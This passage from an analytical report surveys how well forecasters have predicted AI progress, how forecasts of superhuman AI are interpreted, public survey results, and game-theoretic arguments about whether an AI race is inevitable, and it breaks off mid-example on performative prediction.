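Some forecasters have done better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to make forecasts for 2025. The 421 participants were unusually bullish, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the organizers.

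| Question | Value given in survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
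| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, although the near-perfect result on FrontierMath makes the group look more accurate than it was. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model that raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and these errors offset each other in the combined figure.

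Forecasters did much worse on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the miss. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion. They also expected far more public concern than there was, even though AI progressed roughly as they expected in 2025. Rapid progress may therefore not be enough to make voters demand regulation.

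Forecasters who expect rapid AI progress can overestimate its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July. In February they also judged that AI was speeding up AI research by less than the scenario had assumed. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, their group put this speedup five months ahead of the scenario. This reversal within nine months suggests that the speedup is hard to measure, though it may also have grown quickly.

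### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. He judged whether each was too slow, too fast or about right, but did not compute a single score for each group. Some predictions were formal forecasts from LEAP, whose panel he had joined in August 2025. Others were looser, such as remarks by company leaders and numbers from his own March 2025 article.

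Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Researchers did somewhat better but were still too slow. Several of the misses were large:

- Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026. It had already reached $100 billion in July.
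- In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the order of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasters failed to anticipate that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem until almost the day it did. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, still gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work elsewhere seem to fail on it. LEAP's panelists had disagreed widely about the prize problems all along. The most bullish quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040,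 while the least bullish quarter gave 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

Todd's choice of questions probably makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. Many of the questions concern mathematics, coding or benchmarks, where a computer can check answers and companies can train their models on similar problems. One surprise in mathematics can therefore count several times. Grace's 2016 survey also asked about folding laundry and playing Angry Birds, and some of its forecasts were too early while others were too late. Forecasters did better on the slower-moving subjects that Todd includes. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

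Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also exposes those that underestimate progress first. A forecast of 32% by December is wrong as soon as the score passes 32%, which can happen months early, while a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but in October it was too early to tell. Early scoring can't explain a miss of several decades on the Millennium problems, though.

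Company leaders' forecasts look accurate in Todd's account but poor in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks public predictions. By September it had settled five. The forecast of an Olympiad gold medal was right, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong. The other three were company leaders' predictions for the end of 2025, and all were wrong: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Five forecasts are very few, and the ledger includes only the most prominent ones. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, whereas Todd counts it as nearly right.

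Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18. It isn't clear how to extend this to longer forecasts, because 18 months of data can't distinguish a fixed delay from a proportional one. If leaders are typically up to a year late, "AGI in three years" means three to four years. If things take up to three times as long as they say, it means three to nine.

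### Benchmarks and the date of superhuman AI

Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks in the 2025 survey does little to show whether their HLMI timelines are right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that these forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for HLMI, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But the same reasoning would support later dates, because participants who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.39).

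A timeline combines two estimates: how fast AI is improving and how much further it has to go. Benchmark results test only the first estimate. Suppose AI gains ten points a year on some measure of ability, and one forecaster thinks superhuman AI requires another 30 points while another thinks it requires 200. Their benchmark forecasts will be identical and equally accurate every year, yet their dates for superhuman AI are 17 years apart. Epoch AI describes a real disagreement of this kind between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ over how much a rising benchmark score means. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of well-defined problems with quick feedback, and an AI could master them without being able to run a research project in a large, messy codebase.

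The tournament also gives little help in judging longer-range forecasts. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including those from AI. Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, although only five domain experts answered. If Bostrom doesn't affirm it, the result will hardly distinguish the two groups, since they gave that outcome probabilities of 99% and 91%. If he does, the experts will look much more accurate, but too late to be of much use to anyone who wanted to prepare.

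The basic difficulty with scoring forecasts of superhuman AI is that it will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can build up a track record of predicting it. Until it arrives, the only forecasts that can be shown wrong are those whose dates have already passed.

### What a regulator can take from this

For questions a year or two ahead, regulators should start with the current trend and the median forecast of a large group, and be wary of any single expert's forecast. They should also allow for AI reaching a given level well before the median date, particularly in mathematics and coding. Todd expected a 97% score on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI came within three points of that in 2026. If a rule takes two years to write and bring into force, regulators who wait until experts think the danger is two years away could easily finish too late.

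*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, recommends treating forecasts of superhuman AI as scenarios. Governments could prepare for early AGI the way defense planners prepare for a plausible and serious attack, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report also recommends deciding in advance which observations should prompt a change of plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

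With triggers like these, a regulator doesn't have to decide whose timeline is right, but somebody has to be able to tell when they have been met. The companies hold the best data on how far they have automated their own research, so a regulator who relied on the second trigger would need a right to see that data.

Some policies can wait until AI's effects are visible. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to what AI can do, but base workforce policy on observed changes in jobs and productivity. Hinton's forecast supports this distinction, because a government that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have made the shortage worse, however well AI could read scans.

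## How are these forecasts interpreted, and who believes them?

A government is unlikely to prepare for superhuman AI if it thinks the forecasters are deluded or selling something. On 9 September 2026, several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026) replied the next day in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and called the idea of AI programming ever better versions of itself a "rhetorical crutch". Later that month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*).

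People tend to interpret an expert's forecast of superhuman AI as a sincere warning, a sales pitch, a distraction from the harm AI already does, or an honest mistake about how technology spreads. More than one of these can be right. An executive can believe a warning and also profit from it, and a sincere warning can be mistaken.

### Sincere warnings

Some forecasters have given up good jobs to warn people. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

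In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) discusses people who believe that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. He argues that it would be wrong to dismiss these people as charlatans, and points out that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take their claims seriously.

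The policies forecasters request also suggest what they believe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that warns of human extinction, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues want governments to pause or pace frontier AI. Either policy would greatly hurt the leading AI companies, so it would be strange to request it on their behalf.

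Executives' calls for regulation are harder to interpret, because such a call is good evidence of sincerity only if the person making it would bear much of the burden. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to the US Senate that the government license powerful AI models, but said the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warns that requiring a license before training would make it hard for small companies and open-source developers to compete with large ones.

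Sincerity is also not accuracy. Herbert Simon presumably believed his failed 1965 forecast of human-level machines.

### Sales pitches

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the forecasts are mainly about money and power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that if a company says it is building humanity's last invention, investors will stop asking when it will make a profit. If it also claims to be the only developer responsible enough to build superintelligence safely, governments may leave it alone. A forecast of AGI in five to twenty years suits such a company because the date is near enough to justify investing now but too distant for anyone to hold the company to it.

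His main example is OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023. The board fired Altman over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company abandoned its talk of saving humanity as soon as it conflicted with investors' interests. The episode shows that employees and Microsoft had more power than the board, but employees and Microsoft could have believed the warnings about AI and still thought OpenAI would be safer with Altman in charge.

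The view that these forecasts are sales pitches also doesn't easily explain why people with nothing to sell made the same basic argument. Turing and Good both made it decades before OpenAI or any of its rivals existed. The most recent forecasts also predict dates too soon to fit O'Sullivan's window of five to twenty years. A forecaster who expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 will soon have to explain the error if it doesn't appear.

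A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. Todd found company leaders' recent predictions only slightly too optimistic.

### Distractions

O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that politicians have limited time and political capital, so attention to superintelligence leaves less of both for problems such as privacy, discrimination and unreliable products. He gave two examples from 2023. Altman's Senate testimony won praise from both parties, although Altman avoided hard questions about OpenAI's existing products by talking about hypothetical future ones. The White House then negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies that applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

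O'Sullivan makes the same complaint about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labor but placed its strongest obligations on very large models. He argues that future systems get attention while content moderators with psychological trauma and warehouse workers monitored by software are neglected. Sinha, writing in September 2026, complains that safety concerns have taken over the public conversation about AI at least once a year since 2023.

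These examples show that governments have made policy for future AI. Showing that this distracted them from present harms would also require evidence that they would otherwise have done more about those harms. The European Union's AI Act covers both future AI and present harms, as O'Sullivan acknowledges. A survey experiment found that warnings about extinction did not make ordinary readers less concerned about present harms, though legislators with crowded schedules may respond differently.

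The argument also depends on how far away superintelligence is. O'Shaughnessy called superintelligence speculative, partly because AI was not guaranteed to keep improving as it had. Three years later, AI is still improving quickly. If an SAR arrives in 2027, governments already in office will have to control it, and their limited attention becomes a reason to start work on the problem.

### Honest errors: "AI as normal technology"

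The fourth reading is that AI matters and forecasters are sincere, but they misunderstand how inventions change the world. Its best-known statement is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI and that it is not like a new species that acts on its own. The word does not imply that AI's effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

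Their argument relies on a standard distinction in the study of technology, which Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, applies to AI:

1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns the methods into useful products, such as AI tools for writing code.
3. Diffusion spreads the products, first to early adopters and then to the rest of society, as people and organizations change how they work.

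Each stage takes time. A model can do very well on a test without being reliable enough for a hospital, and a hospital that buys a reliable product still has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. A forecaster who sees rapid progress in the first stage and expects society to change at the same speed will predict that change much too early. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes a related criticism of "speculative non-fiction" that treats AGI as a kind of philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

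Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, so they see little use in planning now for a world with superintelligence. They expect people to be better able to prepare if and when it comes. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell takes this to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature and probably aimed at the wrong problems.

In a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added a condition, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the continuity, such as AI that improves itself without human help. When Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its own research, he replied that automating tasks, automating a whole process, speeding up progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are different things. He noted that many companies still need engineers even though AI already writes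 nearly all their code. He expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, and thinks this human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control.

Narayanan thinks that control could break down if a company closed the loop and removed the people. He calls closing the loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence itself or the amount of computing power a company uses. So a person can think AI is a normal technology and still want to regulate the development that the AI Futures Project fears.

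Critics of the essay mostly attack the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that organizations are slow to adopt new tools, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from AI's gradual early effects that it is continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting something very like AGI within a few decades, and says "normal" is the wrong word for that. Some opponents of the AI industry dislike the label too, including Watters (2026), who criticized it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education.

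Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy within a year or two. This fits the record so far, since AI has solved famous mathematical problems without much effect on employment or GDP. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an SAR will arrive soon, because an SAR doesn't have to spread beyond one AI company, and AI companies are already eager to use one.

For now, though, both sides expect much the same thing. The *AI 2027* scenario also has AI research speeding up inside a company before most of society changes, so the small effect on GDP is poor evidence against it. METR's report on Anthropic is more useful evidence, because METR thinks automation there has already led to faster progress, and Narayanan says people should not take that link for granted. If METR is right, the condition Narayanan attached to his framework matters more than it did in July.

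### How promises become commitments

It is possible to study what a forecast does without deciding whether it is true. This is the approach of the sociology of expectations, a field that the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente helped to found in the 1990s. Its main idea is that promises about a technology change how people behave long before the technology works:

1. Someone promises that a technology will do great things. Vague promises attract the widest support and survive failure best, because supporters can quietly change what they are promising.
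2. The promise recruits investors, researchers and officials. They may want different things from the technology, but none of them wants to be left out.
3. They begin to make plans that assume the technology will arrive, and their rivals feel they have to do the same.
4. By now people have staked money and careers on the promise, and it has turned into a commitment.

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarizes Bareis and Katzenbach's conclusion as a "lock-in" effect, in which earlier investments and promises create pressure to deliver.

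At OpenAI, for example, AGI went from a promise about machine intelligence to a financial target. In 2018 the company promised to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and by April 2025 it was raising up to $40 billion to pursue it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

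The forecasts could still be true. O'Sullivan argues that prophecies of AGI are self-fulfilling because they draw money and talent away from other kinds of AI. If so, the forecasts may be coming true partly because people believed them, which makes it odd to dismiss them as fiction.

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the same sociology to argue that AGI is a case of "deep hype", which promises to transform civilization at some undefined time. Because the time is undefined, nobody can check the promise, and the excitement can go on attracting investment for decades, whereas ordinary hype about a particular product fades when the product disappoints. Venture capitalists benefit because they make their money by betting on technologies that don't exist yet.

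The paper examines statements by AGI's promoters and sorts the uncertainties they exploit into nine areas. Four are about the technology: what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty in each area leaves room for grand promises and helps private companies present themselves as the rightful guardians of the future.

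Some forecasts are hard to test. In 2024, Altman said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean six years or twenty. But Lifland and colleagues define their milestones and give odds by date, so evidence against their forecasts could appear fairly soon.

The paper's evidence is thin in other ways. It gives no rule for choosing the statements, so readers can't tell how typical they are. Belsunces Gonçalves claims that changes in timelines often reflect funding cycles, but never compares the dates of forecasts and funding rounds, which would be a fairly easy test. The theory also fits almost anything, so it can't help anyone tell hype from a sound forecast. Near and distant dates both count as deep hype, as do utopias and catastrophes, and promoters seem to gain power whether they demand regulation or oppose it.

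### Do rival camps all think the future is settled?

Oldenburg and Papyshev claim more broadly that people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI all treat its path as fixed. They chose one manifesto-like text from each of three camps and analyzed each using the same four groups of questions: what future society will look like, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and whether people can still change AI's direction.

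| Camp | Text | Expected future | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Human extinction or loss of control | Whether governments halt development |
| Accelerationist | Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Growing abundance | Whether they leave markets free |
| Critical | Distributed AI Research Institute, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Deeper inequality | Whether communities gain power over research and can refuse harmful systems |

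Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp sees AI's future as "inevitable and predetermined" unless people adopt that camp's solution. They think this view has entered government policy and narrowed the options officials consider. They would prefer regulators to run small trials, record the harm AI actually does, and revise the rules as they learn.

MIRI's forecast is a problem for this conclusion because it is conditional. MIRI predicts disaster unless someone stops the development of superintelligence, and it asks governments to stop it. This forecast contradicts the claim that superhuman AI will come whatever people do. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves observe that the Distributed AI Research Institute does not regard AI as inevitable and believes people can reject it.

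Their method also makes the result less surprising. They set out to investigate how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", which assumes much of what they report finding. They also use "determinism" so broadly that they find it even in the EU's AI Act. Their reason is that the law sorts AI systems into risk categories in advance, but by that standard nearly every law meant to prevent harm is deterministic.

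A weaker version of their claim seems right. Each camp presents its remedy as nearly the only one, and people who accept this may lose interest in partial measures.

Close reading can reveal a text's assumptions and omissions, and who would benefit if people believed it, but not whether people did believe it or what they did next. One reader of MIRI's text may demand a ban, while another may decide that everyone is doomed and stop following the news. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Studying more texts would not solve this problem. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for the hidden assumptions behind fears of AI catastrophe. Their review gives a much better picture of the literature than three manifestos can, but it doesn't show how readers responded.

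### What the public expects

Most people in Sweden do not expect superhuman AI. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey from June to October 2024, to which 1,026 of 4,046 randomly selected adults responded. Only 28.4% of respondents thought AI would lead to machines that could do every kind of job as well as humans, and about 13% expected this within ten years.

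Slightly more people, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and just under 10% expected them within ten years. This is strange because a superintelligence ought to be harder to build than a machine that matches ordinary workers. Perhaps some respondents imagined a computer that excels at intellectual work but can't do manual jobs such as plumbing. Others may have been expressing worry rather than making a forecast.

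The survey asked whether each development would happen, not how likely it was, so these figures are not probabilities. Someone who gave superintelligence a 40% chance should have answered that it would not happen. The question about jobs resembles AI Impacts' question on the full automation of labor, for which researchers' combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. The Swedish public may therefore not be much more skeptical than the experts on that question. Respondents who said they knew more about AI tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later, though the correlation was weak (0.14).

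In Germany, the public finds superhuman AI more likely than experts do. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, how likely various developments were within ten years. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios. The results below are on a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen"), so they are not probabilities.

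| "In 10 years, AI..." | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | −5.9 | +17.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| has its own consciousness | −51.7 | −10.7 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| Average for all scenarios | +25.2 | +12.7 |

The two groups largely agreed about which scenarios were more likely than others (correlation 0.73). Experts usually expected more from AI than the public did, but the scenarios in the table are exceptions. The German public rated the scenario in which AI escapes human control only slightly above its average for all scenarios, so the rating doesn't show that Germans are convinced this will happen. The experts rated it far below their own average. They differed from the public mainly in making sharper distinctions between the scenarios and doubting the ones that sound most like science fiction.

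Americans gave much earlier dates in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and other minds. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. At the end of that year, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI in 2032, and the AI Impacts researchers' combined date for HLMI was 2047. The Sentience Institute survey did not define its terms, so the public and the experts may not have been forecasting the same things. Some respondents may have thought that ChatGPT was nearly an AGI already. The public's date for AGI, 2025, was too early by LEAP's definition. Its date for superintelligence, 2028, no longer seems extreme compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but this is little evidence of foresight because respondents were not told what the word meant.

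The surveys provide little evidence that the public has absorbed experts' timelines. Whether ordinary people seem more or less skeptical than experts depends heavily on the question asked, and all of the surveys predate the warnings of autumn 2026.

The Sentience Institute argued that if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more support for AI laws. In its survey, 63% of respondents supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. But it reported the median forecast date and the level of support separately, so we can't tell whether the people who expect superintelligence soon are the ones who want to ban it.

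## Does a forecast show that superhuman AI is inevitable?

A timeline, however short, cannot show that superhuman AI will arrive regardless of what people do. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues describes what happens if nobody slows AI development, so it is not evidence that attempts to slow it would fail.

Three probabilities are easy to run together here:

- P(arrival | no slowdown), which conditional timelines estimate
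- P(slowdown), which is a forecast about politics
- P(arrival | a determined attempt to prevent it), which depends on how well restraint works

The inevitability claim is that the third is close to 1. Data on benchmarks and computing power mostly bear on the first.

Even an unconditional forecast of nearly 100% would not show that superhuman AI is inevitable. In 1960 anyone could have predicted with near certainty that Swedes would drive on the left the following year, but only because nobody was about to change the rule. They did drive on the left that year, but it wasn't inevitable, and the government switched traffic to the right in September 1967.

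Some models of AI progress leave out human interference from the start. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, discusses one in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. The model assumes that nothing except limited resources disrupts this process, an assumption he finds highly unlikely. Whether or not he is right, such a model can't be evidence that people are unable to interfere, because it assumes from the outset that they won't.

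"Inevitable" can also mean "sooner or later". In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. There is a decent argument that they can't prevent it. A permanent ban has to hold every year, because somebody only has to build superhuman AI once. If a ban had a constant 2% chance of failing each year, it would more likely than not fail within 35 years.

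But the chance need not be constant. If it started at 2% and halved every ten years, as inspectors gained experience and governments got used to the rule, the ban would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting forever. So the argument for eventual arrival depends on how institutions will behave decades from now, which nobody has a good way to predict.

### Strong and weak determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts to it. Jedlička, citing a 2015 paper by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology dictates how society changes, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum matters more.

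Strong determinism implies that superhuman AI is inevitable if it is possible. This view is hard to defend, because people have to fund an invention and choose to use it. Jedlička prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People also decide whether to fund the research that opens the door.

The weak form fits AI much better. Companies have already built data centers, hired researchers and made promises to investors, which pushes them to continue. But momentum is a matter of degree, and it makes stopping expensive, not impossible.

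Dafoe examines when each side of the debate over technological determinism is right, which makes his paper more useful than the usual argument between them. People have the most freedom to choose their technologies when they face little military or economic competition. When competition is intense, those who refuse a powerful technology lose ground to those who adopt it, and eventually only the adopters are left to make decisions. In hindsight, the technology seems to have spread on its own, even though people chose to adopt it at every step.

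This explains how a person can reject technological determinism and still think AI is unstoppable. Oldenburg and Papyshev give the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, who explicitly rejects technological determinism but, they think, has a deterministic faith in markets. Vinge in 1993 and Good in 1998 also based their claims of inevitability on competition rather than on anything about machines.

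### The race as a game

The strongest argument that superhuman AI is inevitable is that each developer gains by going ahead, whatever the others do. If so, it could arrive even if every developer would prefer that nobody built it yet.

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each race towards superhuman AI or pause. In this invented example, survival is worth 50 points to each country, and control of the resulting AI is worth another 50. The countries share control equally unless only one races, in which case it gets all the control. Racing also risks a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. The risk is 10% if one races and 20% if both do.

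A country that races alone can therefore expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 points, and its rival 0.9 × 50 = 45. If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 75 = 60. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 75, 75 | 45, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 45 | 60, 60 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (90 points against 75) or races (60 against 45). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 60 points each, although each would get 75 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds its payoffs in a similar way, multiplying the value of each outcome by the chance of surviving it and subtracting costs. When the payoffs are ranked in this order, a race is the only outcome its model allows without an agreement.

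The conclusion follows from the payoffs, which governments can change. The next table shows one country's payoffs after each of three changes. An outcome is "stable" if neither country could do better by switching on its own.

| Change | Races alone | Both pause | Both race | Pauses alone | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 75 | 60 | 45 | Both race |
| Verification with a 70% chance of catching a secret racer in time | 69 | 75 | 60 | 55.5 | Both pause, or both race |
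| A certain penalty of 20 for racing | 70 | 75 | 40 | 45 | Both pause |
| Greater danger: 30% if one races, 40% if both do | 70 | 75 | 45 | 35 | Both pause, or both race |

Verification works because a country that catches another cheating can start racing too, which leaves the cheat with 60 points instead of 90. With a 70% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69 points, less than the 75 from keeping the agreement. Cheating is the worse choice whenever the chance of being caught is above 50%, so inspectors don't have to be perfect. But they have to find a secret project before it succeeds, or the cheat still gets 90 points.

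*Agreements Have a Clock* adds that a country will accept verification only if the burden is no greater than its gain from cooperation, which is 15 points here. That burden might include letting foreign inspectors into its data centers, and a government that valued its secrets highly could refuse for that reason alone.

Of the three changes, only a penalty makes pausing the better choice even when the rival races. But a penalty requires someone with the authority to impose it. A government can fine a company or cut off its chips, but no one has the same authority over the United States or China. A race between companies in one country should therefore be much easier to stop than a race between countries.

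*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that fear of losing control makes a race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather pause if it trusted the other to pause too. In the example, this happens once the risk from a single racer exceeds 25%, because a less than 75% chance of 100 points is worth less on average than a safe 75. Both countries may still race, because a country that pauses while its rival races is exposed to most of the danger and gets no share of control. If the risk from one racer is 30%, a country that fears losing control should pause alone only if its joining the race would raise the risk above about 53%.

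The greater the danger, the less a country needs to trust its rival. With risks of 30% and 40%, it should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to pause. With risks of 50% and 60%, 17% is enough. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore concludes that an agreement could be possible even if verification is far from perfect.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its model assumes that a country that wins by racing has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. In the model, the advantage a country gains by racing shrinks as uncertainty about the technology grows, so a country that can't tell whether cutting corners will put it ahead has less reason to cut them.

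A government that sees little danger may not face a dilemma. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 points each per round if there is no risk of disaster, while two safe ones earn 1 each. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones only when the maximum risk is above about 13%. Players who think the risk is lower than that would see no dilemma for a treaty to solve.

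The race argument therefore depends on what leaders believe about the danger. A leader who accepts Christiano's "coin flip" estimate of the risk from full-speed development faces very different expected payoffs from one who puts the risk at 1%. Two-player tables also leave out a lot, including the additional projects to watch when there are more players and the disagreements within governments about all of these numbers.

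### Forecasts that change what they predict

In a trust dilemma, believing that a race is inevitable can cause one. Two countries that would both rather pause will race if each is convinced that the other will.

The sociologist Merton named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His main example was a sound bank that fails because of a rumor that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and no bank can pay everyone at once. Another was a war that two nations believe to be inevitable. Each arms in defense and sees the other's defenses as a threat, and the preparations help bring about the war. Merton noted that the prophet will then cite events as proof of having been right all along.

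Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as a false belief. If superhuman AI would have come in 2027 anyway, a forecast of 2027 is correct rather than self-fulfilling, even if it encouraged a few investors. Merton mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy".

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Two separate answers came in 1954, one from Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events* and one from Herbert Simon, whose forecast about machines later failed badly. Simon was interested in election forecasts, which can help the leading candidate if voters join the winning side or hurt that candidate if voters sympathize with the underdog.

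They showed that a forecaster can often allow for her own influence. Let p be the published probability and R(p) the true probability once people have reacted to it. A forecast is self-confirming if R(p) = p. On a graph of R(p) against p, R is a curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, and the self-confirming forecasts are where it meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at least once, so a self-confirming forecast exists.

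Here is an invented example for AI. Suppose that superhuman AI has a 0.6 chance of arriving by some date if nobody governs it. Publishing a forecast p frightens governments into effective restraint with probability 0.5p, and effective restraint always prevents the arrival. Then

R(p) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5p) = 0.6 − 0.3p.

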